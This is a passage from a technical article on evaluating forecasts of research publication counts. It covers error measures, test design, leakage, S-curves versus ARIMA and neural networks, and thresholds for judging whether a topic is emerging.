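MAE = (3,388 + 5,666 + 11,067)/3 = 6,707

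MAPE = (3,388/12,121 + 5,666/14,399 + 11,067/19,800)/3 = (28.0% + 39.3% + 55.9%)/3 = 41.1%

MASE = 6,707/1,257.6 = 5.3

The MASE divisor equals the yearly drift because the total rose every year from 2017 to 2022.

The naive forecast has a MASE of 5.3, even though the scale is based on its own errors. This is because the scale uses forecasts one year ahead from when the field was smaller, while the test covers forecasts up to three years ahead. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that this mismatch often produces scores far above 1 at long horizons. Linear drift has a MASE of 3.3 and still beats the naive forecast over the same three years. The remedy is to calculate the scale over the same horizons as the test. In the training data, naive forecasts one, two and three years ahead were off by an average of 1,258, 2,637 and 3,833 papers.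 Dividing by the mean of these, 2,576, gives scores of 2.6, 1.6 and 0.3.

R² depends just as much on the benchmark. Linear drift has an R² of 0.59 measured against the naive forecast, but −1.18 measured against the mean of the three test counts. If a study reports R² without naming the benchmark, readers cannot tell whether the forecast was good.

### Small topics, large topics and outliers

Percentage errors become very large when counts are small. The conferences had one paper on retrieval-augmented generation in 2023, so a forecast of five would have been off by 400 percent, though only by four papers. If no papers had appeared, the MAPE would have been undefined. Some software leaves out the zeros, so the MAPE ignores the error when a model predicts papers on a topic that has died out.

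MAPE also favours low forecasts. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100 percent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Suppose a topic will have either 10 papers next year or, if it takes off, 100. Forecasting 10 gives an error of 90 percent if it takes off, and forecasting 100 gives an error of 900 percent if it doesn't. Forecasting 10 therefore gives the lower expected MAPE unless the chance of a take-off exceeds 91 percent. This makes MAPE a poor measure for choosing a model meant to detect emergence.

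The best forecast depends on the error measure. If the chance of a take-off is 20 percent, forecasting the median, 10 papers, gives the lowest expected MAE, while forecasting the mean, 28 papers, gives the lowest expected RMSE. *Operational Research* (2023) cites work by Kolassa that makes this point in general terms and concludes that it makes little sense to judge a single forecast by several measures. Hewamalage and colleagues are less strict and recommend choosing one main measure and using others as a check.

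RMSE has a different drawback when an analyst pools topics of different sizes, because an error on a large topic can mask a complete failure to forecast a new one. Suppose a model is off by 500 papers on a topic with 5,000 and forecasts no papers for a new topic that gets 50. The RMSE is 355. A perfect forecast for the new topic would lower it only to 354.

MASE puts topics on a common scale, but it can become very large for a topic that has just taken off. If the training counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the average change between consecutive counts is 0.4. If the forecast is then 15 papers and 20 appear, the error of 5 is divided by 0.4 to give a MASE of 12.5, even though the forecast predicted most of the increase. If the training counts are all equal, the average change is zero and MASE is undefined.

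The analyst must also choose how to average over topics. Cerqueira (2025), in *ModelRadar*, writes that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough. They may disagree when a few errors are extreme. Glavackij and colleagues made 296 forecasts for 148 arXiv categories with S-curves and with ARIMA. The median MAPE was slightly lower for S-curves (36.3 percent) than for ARIMA (38.2 percent). The mean was much higher for S-curves (984.8 percent) than for ARIMA (49.6 percent), because in a minority of cases the fitted S-curve predicted explosive growth that never came. Forecasting zero papers every month would have given a MAPE of 100 percent, far below the S-curves' mean.

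The median error describes a typical topic, while the mean also reflects rare, very large errors. Since emergence is rare, a study should report both and separately show the errors for topics that surged.

### Why one series and one origin are not enough

In the conference test, drift on logarithms was much more accurate than linear drift. Repeating the test from earlier origins gives different results. Each row below shows the MAPE over the three years after an origin, for forecasts that use only counts up to that origin.

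| Forecast origin | Naive | Linear drift | Drift on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28% | 10% | 62% |
| 2020 | 31% | 7% | 29% |
| 2021 | 30% | 12% | 23% |
| 2022 | 41% | 25% | 4% |
| Average | 32% | 13% | 30% |

Linear drift was the most accurate method from three of the four forecast origins. In 2019, the log model's forecast was based on growth continuing at about 49 percent a year. It predicted 18,040 papers for 2022, more than twice the actual number.

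This doesn't show that linear drift is better either. The four test periods overlap, the 2019 forecasts rest on three counts, and all the results come from one series. A different model might be more accurate on another series.

The comparison also doesn't show which model family is more accurate, because all three forecasts come from ARIMA(0,1,0) models, with or without a constant and logarithms. Their errors from the 2022 origin range from 4 to 41 percent. A neural network with a 15 percent error would have been more accurate than two of these models and less accurate than the third. To compare families, an analyst needs a rule for choosing a model within each one, applied the same way across many origins and topics.

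Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends fixing the criteria in advance and collecting a large sample of errors. The datasets should be chosen just as carefully. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, cite an analysis in which picking four favourable datasets could make 46 percent of the compared models look like the best.

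### Test designs

A single split divides every series at the same date, so it measures how accurate forecasts made on that date would have been. Adding topics makes this estimate more precise, but doesn't show whether the same model would have done well two years earlier.

A rolling-origin test measures how accurate a method tends to be when an analyst uses it year after year. The analyst can keep all earlier counts at each origin, which suits short series, or drop the oldest ones, which may help after a structural break. The analyst should report errors separately for each horizon, since a model that predicts next month well may predict poorly three years ahead.

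Splitting the data by topic means training a pooled model on some topics and testing it on others, which shows whether the patterns it learns carry over to technologies it wasn't trained on. Glavackij and colleagues chose this design to test their network on both early and late stages of a category's growth.

An analyst who applies a pooled model to a new technology is forecasting a topic the model was not trained on. A realistic test therefore involves training the model on some topics up to the forecast origin and testing it on other topics after that date. Meyer and colleagues call this combination the current best practice, though few tests of pretrained models use it.

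Randomly assigning months to training and test data is common elsewhere in machine learning but unsuitable for a growing topic. If the training data includes March and May, the model can estimate April's count by interpolating between them, without having to forecast.

### Scoring prediction intervals

The simplest check on a prediction interval is its coverage, the fraction of actual counts that fall inside it. Good 95 percent intervals should contain about 95 of 100 independent outcomes, and anything from 91 to 99 would be unsurprising. For the conference totals from 2023 to 2025, the log model's intervals contain all three counts and the linear drift intervals contain none. Three neighbouring years from one forecast origin are too few to estimate coverage, but three misses are a bad sign for 95 percent intervals.

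Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, because an interval from zero to a million papers would contain every count. Quantile loss also takes account of width. A quantile is a value that the actual count should fall below with a stated probability τ. If q is the forecast of that quantile and y the actual count, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

If a model puts the 90 percent quantile at 100 papers and 120 appear, the quantile loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If 80 appear, it is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Counts above this quantile should be rare, so they produce a larger loss than equal errors below it. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error. Averaging the loss over several quantiles scores the whole predicted distribution.

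The ends of a 95 percent interval are the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles. The losses for the 2025 conference total of 19,800 papers are as follows.

| Model | 95% interval | Loss at lower end | Loss at upper end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drift | 10,800 to 14,220 | 225 | 5,441 | 5,666 |
| Drift on logarithms | 10,370 to 33,870 | 236 | 352 | 588 |

The log model's interval is almost seven times as wide, but its total loss is about a tenth as large. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, reports coverage, width and an interval score that penalises both misses and excessive width. The usual interval score for a 95 percent interval is 40 times the sum in the table, so it ranks models the same way.

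The score has to match the kind of forecast. Kong and colleagues point out that reducing a predicted distribution to its median before scoring changes what the test measures. For emerging technologies, this discards the upper quantiles, which are the most useful part. A model may give a small topic a median of 10 papers and a 10 percent chance of more than 100, and scoring only the median ignores that chance.

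### Whether a difference exceeds chance

The standard test for two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each period, the analyst calculates the difference in loss,

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

where L can be the absolute error, the squared error or another loss. The test divides the average difference by its standard error, after allowing for correlation between neighbouring periods. In a large sample, a ratio beyond about ±2 would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

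With many topics, it is tempting to treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. But topics often rise together, for example when conferences accept more papers or researchers start writing faster with AI. A model that forecasts high growth then beats a cautious one on most topics for the same reason. If n topics have loss differences with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the average is

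σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

Suppose one model's error is lower by an average of 4 percentage points over 100 topics, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the topics are independent, the standard error of the average is 2 points, so the average is 2 standard errors from zero, just enough to count as significant. If the differences have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between topics, the standard error is 11 points and the average is only 0.4 standard errors from zero, because the 100 topics contain about as much information as three independent ones.

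A simple remedy is to average the loss differences over all topics in each period and run the test on these averages. The sample size is then the number of periods. A three-year split of yearly counts therefore provides only three observations, however many topics it covers, so reliable evidence requires more forecast origins.

Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, develop tests of whether two forecasting methods are equally accurate across many series. They separate each loss difference into a lasting part, the effect of shocks common to all series, and noise. They compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries and found strong evidence of common shocks and little difference in accuracy. They also provide a test for groups of series. This would be useful if one model were better on small topics and another on large ones, since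 these differences could cancel in the overall average.

Two models may differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the Diebold–Mariano test is less able to detect a real difference when loss differences are strongly correlated over time, which can happen when the benchmark is a naive forecast. Comparing many models creates the opposite risk, that one looks better by luck. For an analyst testing ten models against the naive forecast, a cautious significance threshold is 0.5 percent for each comparison instead of 5 percent.

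### Leakage and hindsight

An otherwise well-designed test can mislead if the model has information from after the forecast origin. A pooled model, which is trained on many topics at once, can get this information from other topics. Glavackij and colleagues split their data by topic, so the training topics covered the same calendar months as the test topics. The network could therefore learn how arXiv as a whole grew in the months it had to forecast, while each ARIMA model had only the earlier part of its own series.

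Training on related series that run through the test period can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model trained on bus, road and train traffic. The MAE was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period and 248 when they ran through it, although the model never saw the metro data. Those series were very closely related. In a harder case, Meyer and colleagues forecast the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash with a model trained on 484 series, including seven other stock indices. Extending those seven through 2020 lowered the average error up to 1 May from about 217 to 190.

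The effect on arXiv may be smaller, because the network's only input was the previous count, without a date. The safe remedy is to use a single cut-off for all topics and remove every training count later than the forecast origin, including counts for topics outside the test. For pretrained models, the test has to start after the latest training data of any model compared.

Search terms can also bring later knowledge into a test. An analyst who tests a 2017 forecast for "3D Gaussian splatting" is using a name that first appeared in the conference data in 2024, and knowing what to search for is already most of the discovery. To avoid this, the analyst should take search terms only from papers published up to the forecast origin, or fit the topic model to those papers alone. A rule fixed in advance, such as counting later papers that cite the early ones, can then track a topic when its name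 changes.

Databases add some papers late, so a test on past data can train the model on papers that were not yet in the database at the forecast date. Dated copies of the database solve this problem. Without them, the analyst can use the date each record was added, or reduce the last few training counts by the usual shortfall. The final count is still the right one for scoring the forecast.

Smoothing has a similar effect if the analyst does it before splitting the data. A three-year average centred on 2022 gives 9,576 papers for the conference series, but it includes the 2023 total that the model is supposed to predict. Averages, scaling and seasonal adjustment should use only counts up to the forecast origin.

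Choosing which technologies to test can introduce hindsight, and this form of hindsight is the hardest to notice. Suppose ten of 100 small topics take off. A model that forecasts a take-off for every topic is wrong about 90 of them, but it would appear perfect if tested only on the ten successes. The test sample, like the training pool, should therefore include every topic that met a size limit at the forecast origin, with publication counts of zero for topics that later disappear.

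Hindsight can also affect a model's design, even when the test sample is complete. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds of their early-warning rule on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested it on data from 2023 to 2025. But they chose the rule's criteria after examining five topics known to have surged, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, whose rise fell within the test period. They acknowledge that the rule's agreement with those five cases is not a measured success rate. A stricter test would derive the criteria from topics that had risen or faded before the forecast origin, then publish forecasts for current topics and compare them with later counts.

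## Which models have forecast publication counts best

Besides ARIMA, exponential smoothing and neural networks, technology forecasters have long used S-curves, which assume that growth will level off. In the 25 studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, S-curves account for 16 of the 72 uses of a forecasting method, more than any other type of model.

### The logistic curve

The best-known S-curve is the logistic:

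y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint, when the count reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest, and b sets the steepness. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), the curve follows from an assumption about the speed of growth:

dy/dt = by(1 − y/K)

On a logistic curve, a topic's relative growth rate is almost the full rate b at 1 percent of its ceiling, b/2 at half its ceiling, and b/10 at 90 percent. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, has its largest absolute growth at 37 percent of its ceiling, so its slowdown lasts longer than its take-off.

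To fit a logistic curve, software starts from guesses for K, b and m, adds up the squared differences between the curve and the counts, and adjusts the three numbers until the sum stops falling. The analyst usually sets limits on each number to rule out absurd values. The curve can describe papers per period or a cumulative count. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) applies it to cumulative patents and warns that estimates of the ceiling can be unstable for young technologies.

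The formula shows why. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as

y(t) ≈ Ke^(−bm) × e^(bt)

Early in a logistic curve, growth is almost exponential. The data then determine the growth rate b and the product Ke^(−bm), but many pairs of ceiling K and midpoint m give the same product. With b = 0.5, a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 8 give 18, 29, 47 and 76 papers in years 0 to 3. A ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 12.6 give 18, 30, 50 and 81. Random variation in such small counts would hide the difference, but by year 15 the curves reach 971 and 7,681 papers.

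A longer series can give a definite but wrong ceiling. Fitted to the six conference totals up to 2022, the logistic curve has a ceiling of about 10,140 papers and an R² of 0.995. It forecasts 9,300, 9,650 and 9,870 papers for the next three years, with an average error of 36 percent. The actual total in 2025 was almost twice the ceiling. The slower growth of 2022 looked like the start of a plateau. A curve with the ceiling fixed at 15,000 still has an R² of 0.98, but forecasts about 12,400 papers for 2025. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of where growth will stop.

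### Three-year forecasts for arXiv categories

Glavackij and colleagues compared S-curves with ARIMA and a pooled neural network on monthly uploads in 148 arXiv categories. They forecast 36 months ahead from two points in each category's history, one-third and two-thirds of the way through, to imitate early and late stages of a technology.

Each history was fitted with its own S-curve and its own ARIMA model. The network, which follows the DeepAR design, learned from about 13,000 six-year windows, each with three years of counts as input and three to predict. It was tested only on categories left out of its training.

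The table shows the MAPE in percent. The rows for early and late histories cover the test categories only.

| Forecasts | S-curve, mean | S-curve, median | ARIMA, mean | ARIMA, median | Network, mean | Network, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 148 categories | 984.8 | 36.3 | 49.6 | 38.2 | – | – |
| Test categories | 2,955.8 | 36.2 | 55.0 | 33.7 | 41.5 | 32.5 |
| Early histories | 5,876.4 | 42.9 | 60.2 | 51.5 | 42.6 | 31.6 |
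| Late histories | 35.2 | 22.9 | 49.7 | 26.7 | 39.0 | 24.9 |

Glavackij and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a simple ARIMA model rather than an S-curve, or the neural network if they need more accuracy. They describe the network's mean error as 13.5 percent lower than ARIMA's, but the difference is 13.5 percentage points, a reduction of about 25 percent.

### Why some S-curves predicted false growth

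The S-curves' enormous mean errors come from a minority of early histories in which the category had not yet grown. A logistic curve has to rise somewhere, so if the data contain no rise, the fitting procedure can place the start of one at the end of the history, where it barely worsens the fit and may even match a chance increase in the last few months.

Suppose a category gets about 2 papers a month. A curve with b = 0.2 and a ceiling of 10,000 that reaches 2 in the last month of data was at 0.2 a year earlier, so its take-off affects only the last few points. Three years later, the curve reaches about 2,110 papers a month. If the category still gets 2, the forecast is off by more than 100,000 percent, and a few such cases are enough to produce the means in the table.

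The fitting method made this more likely. Glavackij and colleagues tried a grid of limits on the curve's parameters and kept the limits that gave the closest fit to past counts. A test on held-back months would have exposed many of the false take-offs. Capping the curve at, say, ten times the highest count so far would also have prevented the worst errors, although it would miss a topic that grew a hundredfold.

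### How far the arXiv results can be trusted

The comparison is unfair to ARIMA. Glavackij and colleagues used ARIMA(1,0,1) for every category because other orders caused convergence problems on some short series. This model doesn't difference the data, so its forecasts return towards the historical mean, which is a poor assumption for growing categories. A random walk with drift would have been a better baseline, and it would always converge because its only coefficient is the average change. The study also doesn't include a naive forecast.

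Their explanation of the result is also puzzling. They say the network improved most on ARIMA when growth was slowing but ARIMA predicted it would keep accelerating. A stationary ARIMA(1,0,1) can't predict accelerating growth, because after the first step its forecasts approach the mean in ever smaller steps.

One possible explanation is that the software allowed autoregressive coefficients above 1. With a coefficient of φ = 1.03, the gap between the latest count and the level μ = c/(1 − φ) grows 2.9-fold in 36 months. A topic with 200 papers a month and a level of 40 would have a forecast of about 504, compared with 65 when φ = 0.95. Glavackij and colleagues don't report the coefficients, so it isn't clear whether this happened. In either case, the network beat one badly suited ARIMA model, and the results don't show that it beats ARIMA models in general.

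The test of the network was also small. A random 10 percent of the categories was used for validation and testing, so the test covered at most about 15 categories and 30 forecasts. With 15 early histories, a single ARIMA forecast with an error 264 percentage points larger would account for the network's whole advantage in mean error. Its advantage in median error, 31.6 percent against 51.5 percent for ARIMA, is harder to attribute to one bad forecast and is the study's best evidence that learning from other topics helps when a history is short. This advantage may still be overstated, because the network had trained on other categories' data from the months it was forecasting.

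On late histories, the most accurate model depends on the error measure. S-curves had the lowest mean and median MAPE, which doesn't fit the advice to prefer ARIMA. ARIMA had the lowest median RMSE, at 9.0 papers a month, compared with 10.6 for the network and 11.4 for S-curves. The network had the lowest mean RMSE, at 18.6, compared with 20.7 for S-curves and 25.1 for ARIMA. With so few categories, these differences could easily be due to chance.

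"Early" is also generous, because arXiv dates from 1991 and the first third of a 30-year history contains ten years of monthly counts. An analyst studying a technology with two years of papers has far less data than any of these models used.

### Automatic selection for wireless topics

Abolfadl and colleagues studied 49 wireless network topics with 15 yearly counts each, which left only 12 for training and three for testing. STL outperformed ARIMA, Prophet and an LSTM, and they take its RMSE of 36.76 papers as evidence of high accuracy.

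The figure alone can't support that. Without a naive forecast for comparison, it isn't clear whether any of the models was worth using. If a typical topic gained or lost 25 papers a year, repeating the latest count would have given a lower error than STL over one year, but if the typical change was 80 papers, STL would have removed more than half of the naive forecast's error. The errors of the other three models are also missing, so STL may have been much more accurate than they were or only slightly. Because yearly counts have no seasonal pattern for STL to separate, a smooth trend may have been enough to produce its result.

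Topic size matters just as much. The forecasts for 2025 range from 11 papers on quality of service to 1,234 on AI and learning algorithms. An error of 37 papers is 3 percent of the largest forecast but more than three times the smallest. A new technology would first appear in the small topics, and a single RMSE for all topics gives almost no information about how accurate the forecasts for those topics are.

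In their related study of computer science papers on arXiv, Abolfadl and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.75 papers for weekly forecasts, 1.18 for monthly ones and 122 for yearly ones, all for the same 24 topics. The weekly forecasts had the lowest RMSE but the largest error relative to the average forecast, at 47 percent, compared with 3 percent for monthly forecasts and 20 percent for yearly ones.

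Both studies also use the forecasts to label topics. In the wireless study, a topic is a "strong signal" if its forecast is above the 40th percentile of all topics. It is a "weak signal" if it lies between the 10th and 40th percentiles and is rising. Topics below the 10th percentile, or without a rising trend, are "noise".

These labels mostly measure how many papers a topic has. Because the cut-off for "strong" is the 40th percentile, about 60 percent of topics get that label in any year, whatever happens to the field. The 29 of 49 topics labelled strong include long-established subjects such as routing protocols and signal processing. A new topic that tripled from 3 papers to 9 would fall below the 10th percentile and be labelled noise.

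A technology's label can also change with the time scale of the forecast. In the arXiv study, which set the cut-off for strong signals at the 50th percentile, federated learning (training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place) was a strong signal in the weekly forecast, noise in the monthly one and a weak signal in the yearly one.

### Predicting changes in share

*PreScience* scores forecasts of how much the share of papers on each of 202 AI topics and 4,334 pairs of topics changes. A paper counts towards a pair if it belongs to both topics. The dataset has about 98,000 papers posted to arXiv from October 2023 to September 2025, and the forecaster predicts the second year's share minus the first year's.

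The methods are simple:

- Linear extrapolation fits a straight line to a topic's monthly counts and extends it.
- Citation momentum adds up the citations a topic's papers have received so far and multiplies the sum by a constant, the same for every topic, to get a number of papers.
- Author momentum does this with the past output of the papers' authors, measured by their number of papers or by their h-index (the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each).

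| Method | R², topics | R², pairs | Correlation, topics | Correlation, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Citation momentum | −2.37 | −2.74 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Author momentum, papers | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Author momentum, h-index | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Citation momentum has the highest correlation for single topics but a very poor R², which is possible because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts and R² does. If three topics gain 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the forecasts are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but the R² is −566. Citations may help an analyst rank topics by growth, but they need to be rescaled to predict how much each topic will grow.

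The benchmark for R² is the average of the actual changes, so a naive forecast of no change scores zero at best. Linear extrapolation and the h-index method therefore both beat the naive forecast. The gain is modest, since an R² of 0.17 means that the squared errors were 17 percent lower than the benchmark's and the RMSE only about 9 percent lower. The gap between 0.15 and 0.17 on 202 topics is too small to rank the two methods.

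These scores don't show how well ARIMA, exponential smoothing or a neural network would forecast topic trends, since none of them has yet been tested on that task in the benchmark. The scores also come from one pair of years in one fast-moving field. Topic pairs were included if they had at least ten papers in either year, so the selection relied on second-year counts that a forecaster would not have had at the end of the first year.

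### Short yearly series in forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions offer much larger samples, though of other kinds of data. The best known are the M competitions, which began in 1982 and are named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) collects results from the third and fourth, M3 and M4, and from a separate tourism competition.

M3 and M4 used the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. For a forecast of 80 and an actual count of 100, the result is 20/90, or 22 percent. The table gives results for yearly series, with sMAPE for M3 and ordinary MAPE for tourism.

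| Method | M3 (645 series) | Tourism (518 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17.9 | 23.6 |
| ARIMA | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic choice | – | 27.7 |
| Exponential smoothing, damped trend | – | 28.2 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 17.1 | – |
| Theta | 16.9 | 23.5 |
| N-BEATS | 15.9 | 21.4 |

ARIMA barely beat the naive forecast on M3's yearly series. On the tourism series, ARIMA and both versions of exponential smoothing did clearly worse than the naive forecast. The tourism series average about 24 values, close to what an analyst might have for an established technology. These results are a strong reason to include a naive forecast in any test on yearly counts.

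Theta, which won the M3 competition, is hardly more complicated. In its usual form it averages a fitted straight line with a smoothed level, so its forecast rises at half the slope of the line. Halving the trend is a sensible precaution across thousands of varied series, but it can make forecasts too low for a field that keeps growing. With a smoothing parameter of 1, Theta's forecasts for the conference series from 2022 have an average error of 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for linear drift.

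The M4 forecasting competition had 100,000 series, of which 23,000 were yearly. The six purely machine-learning entries did badly, and the best of them ranked 23rd out of 60. Slawek Smyl's winning entry combined an LSTM with Holt-Winters smoothing. Its sMAPE was 6.7 percent lower than the best purely statistical entry's on monthly series, but only 1.4 percent lower on yearly ones (13.18 against 13.37). After the competition had ended, Oreshkin and colleagues developed N-BEATS, which lowered the yearly sMAPE to 12.91.

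Neural networks were thus less useful on yearly data, even with thousands of series to learn from. M4's shortest yearly series had 13 values, according to *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019), so the nine conference totals would have been too few for inclusion.

Machine learning did better in the M5 competition, which used daily retail sales. *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that all of the 50 best methods relied on it. Such methods suit large sets of related series with frequent observations. Monthly publication counts for hundreds of topics are closer to this kind of data than yearly counts for a few.

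### Averaging several forecasts

Combined forecasts did well in the competitions more consistently than any single family of models. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The second-placed entry combined seven statistical methods with one machine learning method. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018) describes the third-placed entry, which weighted several common models by their accuracy on held-back data. N-BEATS also combines forecasts, by taking the median from 180 networks.

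Averaging helps because the models' errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 19 percent when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, but by less than 3 percent when it is 0.9. *Forecasting* therefore recommends combining methods that differ from one another. Averaging a random walk with drift and Holt's method would reduce the error little, because both extend the recent trend and would miss a plateau.

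For the conference series, for example, an analyst who doesn't know whether growth is linear or exponential can average the forecasts from linear drift and drift on logarithms. The table shows the MAPE over the three years after each forecast origin.

| Forecast origin | Linear drift | Drift on logarithms | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | 62% | 36% |
| 2020 | 7% | 29% | 12% |
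| 2021 | 12% | 23% | 7% |
| 2022 | 25% | 4% | 15% |
| Average | 13% | 30% | 18% |

The average of the two forecasts was never the least accurate of the three. From 2021 it was the most accurate, because one forecast was too low and the other too high. Linear drift still had the lowest error overall, but an analyst in 2019 could not have known that it would. Equal weights are usually the safest choice for a short series, because weights estimated from two or three past errors would mostly reflect noise.

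### Why the rankings are hard to compare

Studies of research topics differ in almost everything that affects a ranking. The table includes the PubMed forecasts by Ofer and colleagues.

| Study | What it forecasts | Horizon | Methods compared | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glavackij and colleagues | Monthly papers in an arXiv category | 3 years | S-curve, ARIMA(1,0,1), pooled network | Network on early histories |
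| Abolfadl and colleagues | Yearly papers on a wireless topic | Up to 3 years | ARIMA, STL, Prophet, LSTM | STL |
| *PreScience* | Change in an AI topic's share | 1 year | Linear extrapolation, citation and author momentum | Nearly a tie |
| Ofer and colleagues | A biomedical topic's share | 5 years | Lagged value, linear regression, boosted trees | Boosted trees |

No method appears in every row, and the same name can refer to different models. Glavackij and colleagues fixed the ARIMA orders in advance, while a search over many orders could have selected a random walk with drift or a model equivalent to exponential smoothing. Cui and colleagues found smoothing more accurate than ARIMA, but they were forecasting a different quantity, a topic's "trending degree". The two LSTM-based networks are not comparable either, because one was trained on thousands of windows from many categories and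 the other had only 12 yearly counts per topic.

Results also depend on the kind of topic. A forecast of no change is hard to beat for a large, stable category but easy to beat for one that grows by 30 percent a year. A study with mostly stable topics will therefore favour cautious models, regardless of how well they forecast emerging ones. Only the last two studies in the table allow a comparison with a forecast of no change.

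The most accurate model can differ between technologies, even when one study uses the same data source, horizon and measures for each. Tsai and colleagues describe a test by Oliveira and others (2021) that held back the last three years of patent data for two welding methods. Automatic ARIMA was the most accurate for gas metal arc welding. Richards' curve, an S-curve with an adjustable midpoint, gave the best forecast for cold metal transfer, a newer variant of the same process.

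## From a forecast count to a judgement of emergence

Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a topic with 30 papers this year will have 60 in three years. The analyst still has to decide whether that makes it an emerging technology. This decision requires a growth threshold, a deadline for reaching it, and a minimum size. The analyst should set these before making the forecast, because almost any growing topic will pass some threshold chosen afterwards.

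### Choosing a threshold

Researchers use different thresholds to decide whether a topic is emerging. Khanbayov and Kurban count a topic at the five AI conferences as surging if its yearly count at least triples. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, applies a similar rule to PubMed but also requires 100 papers a year by the end. Klavans and colleagues use the citations between papers to sort Scopus into about 100,000 research communities, and look for those whose share of all papers grows by more than 8 percent a year.

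| Study | Growth required | Minimum size | Topics that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Count reaches 3 times its 2022 level in 2023–2025 | 10 papers in 2022 | 13.5% |
| Gracia | Count triples between the year before the forecast and three years after it | 100 papers at the end | 1.4% |
| Klavans and colleagues | Share grows by more than 8% a year up to three years after the forecast | 20 papers at the forecast origin | 4–6% |

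Klavans and colleagues measure growth from a community's past peak:

g = (S(T)/S(P))^(1/(T − P)) − 1

where S(P) is the highest share up to the forecast origin, in year P, and S(T) is the share in the target year T. This keeps a recovery from looking like emergence. In one of their examples, a community's share grew by 14.8 percent a year from 2014 to 2017, but only after a dip. Measured from its 2012 peak, growth was 6.3 percent a year, which is below the threshold.

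Once the field's growth is taken into account, the threshold of tripling is close to that of 8 percent a year. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew 2.27-fold from 2022 to 2025, so a topic whose count tripled over those years gained only 32 percent in share. Growth of 8 percent a year compounds to 26 percent over the same period. Khanbayov and Kurban write that a relative threshold avoids dependence on the field's overall growth, but a relative threshold applied to raw counts still depends on it.

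Topics need a minimum size because small ones can pass almost any threshold by chance. Klavans and colleagues note that a community with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to qualify. A threshold can also be relative, like the percentile labels in the wireless study, but then about the same fraction of topics passes every year.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Surges are so rare that they barely affect average error. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 topics rise from 20 papers to 100 and the rest stay near 20. One model forecasts all 15 surges exactly and is off by 15 percent on the other topics, which gives a MAPE of 14.8 percent. Another model misses every surge but is off by 13 percent on the others. Its MAPE is 14.0 percent, so it would be ranked as the more accurate model.

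The median forecast may never cross the threshold, even when the forecast is well calibrated. Suppose a topic has 30 papers, the median forecast for three years later is 45, and the errors on the log scale are normal with a standard deviation of 0.6. The topic then has a 12 percent chance of reaching the threshold of 90 papers. That is close to the overall frequency of surges at the AI conferences, but an analyst who compares only the median with the threshold would dismiss the topic.

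A better approach is to forecast the probability of a surge and flag every topic above a cut-off. The cut-off depends on the relative harm of false alarms and missed surges. If reviewing a topic takes two hours and catching a surge early is worth 20 hours of work, the analyst should review any topic with a probability above 2/20, or 10 percent.

### A test on 223 AI topics

Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning rule flags topics without forecasting their counts. A topic has to meet four criteria:

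- **Recency:** it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- **Acceleration:** its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- **Spread:** it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- **Scale:** it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They extracted topics from 80,814 conference papers, set the thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, and applied the rule to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They then checked which topics surged by 2025.

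| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Precision is the fraction of flagged topics that surged, 19/71, or 27 percent. Recall is the fraction of surges that the rule flagged, 19/30, or 63 percent. The base rate is the fraction of all topics that surged, 30/223, or 13.5 percent, which is also the precision an analyst could expect from flagging topics at random.

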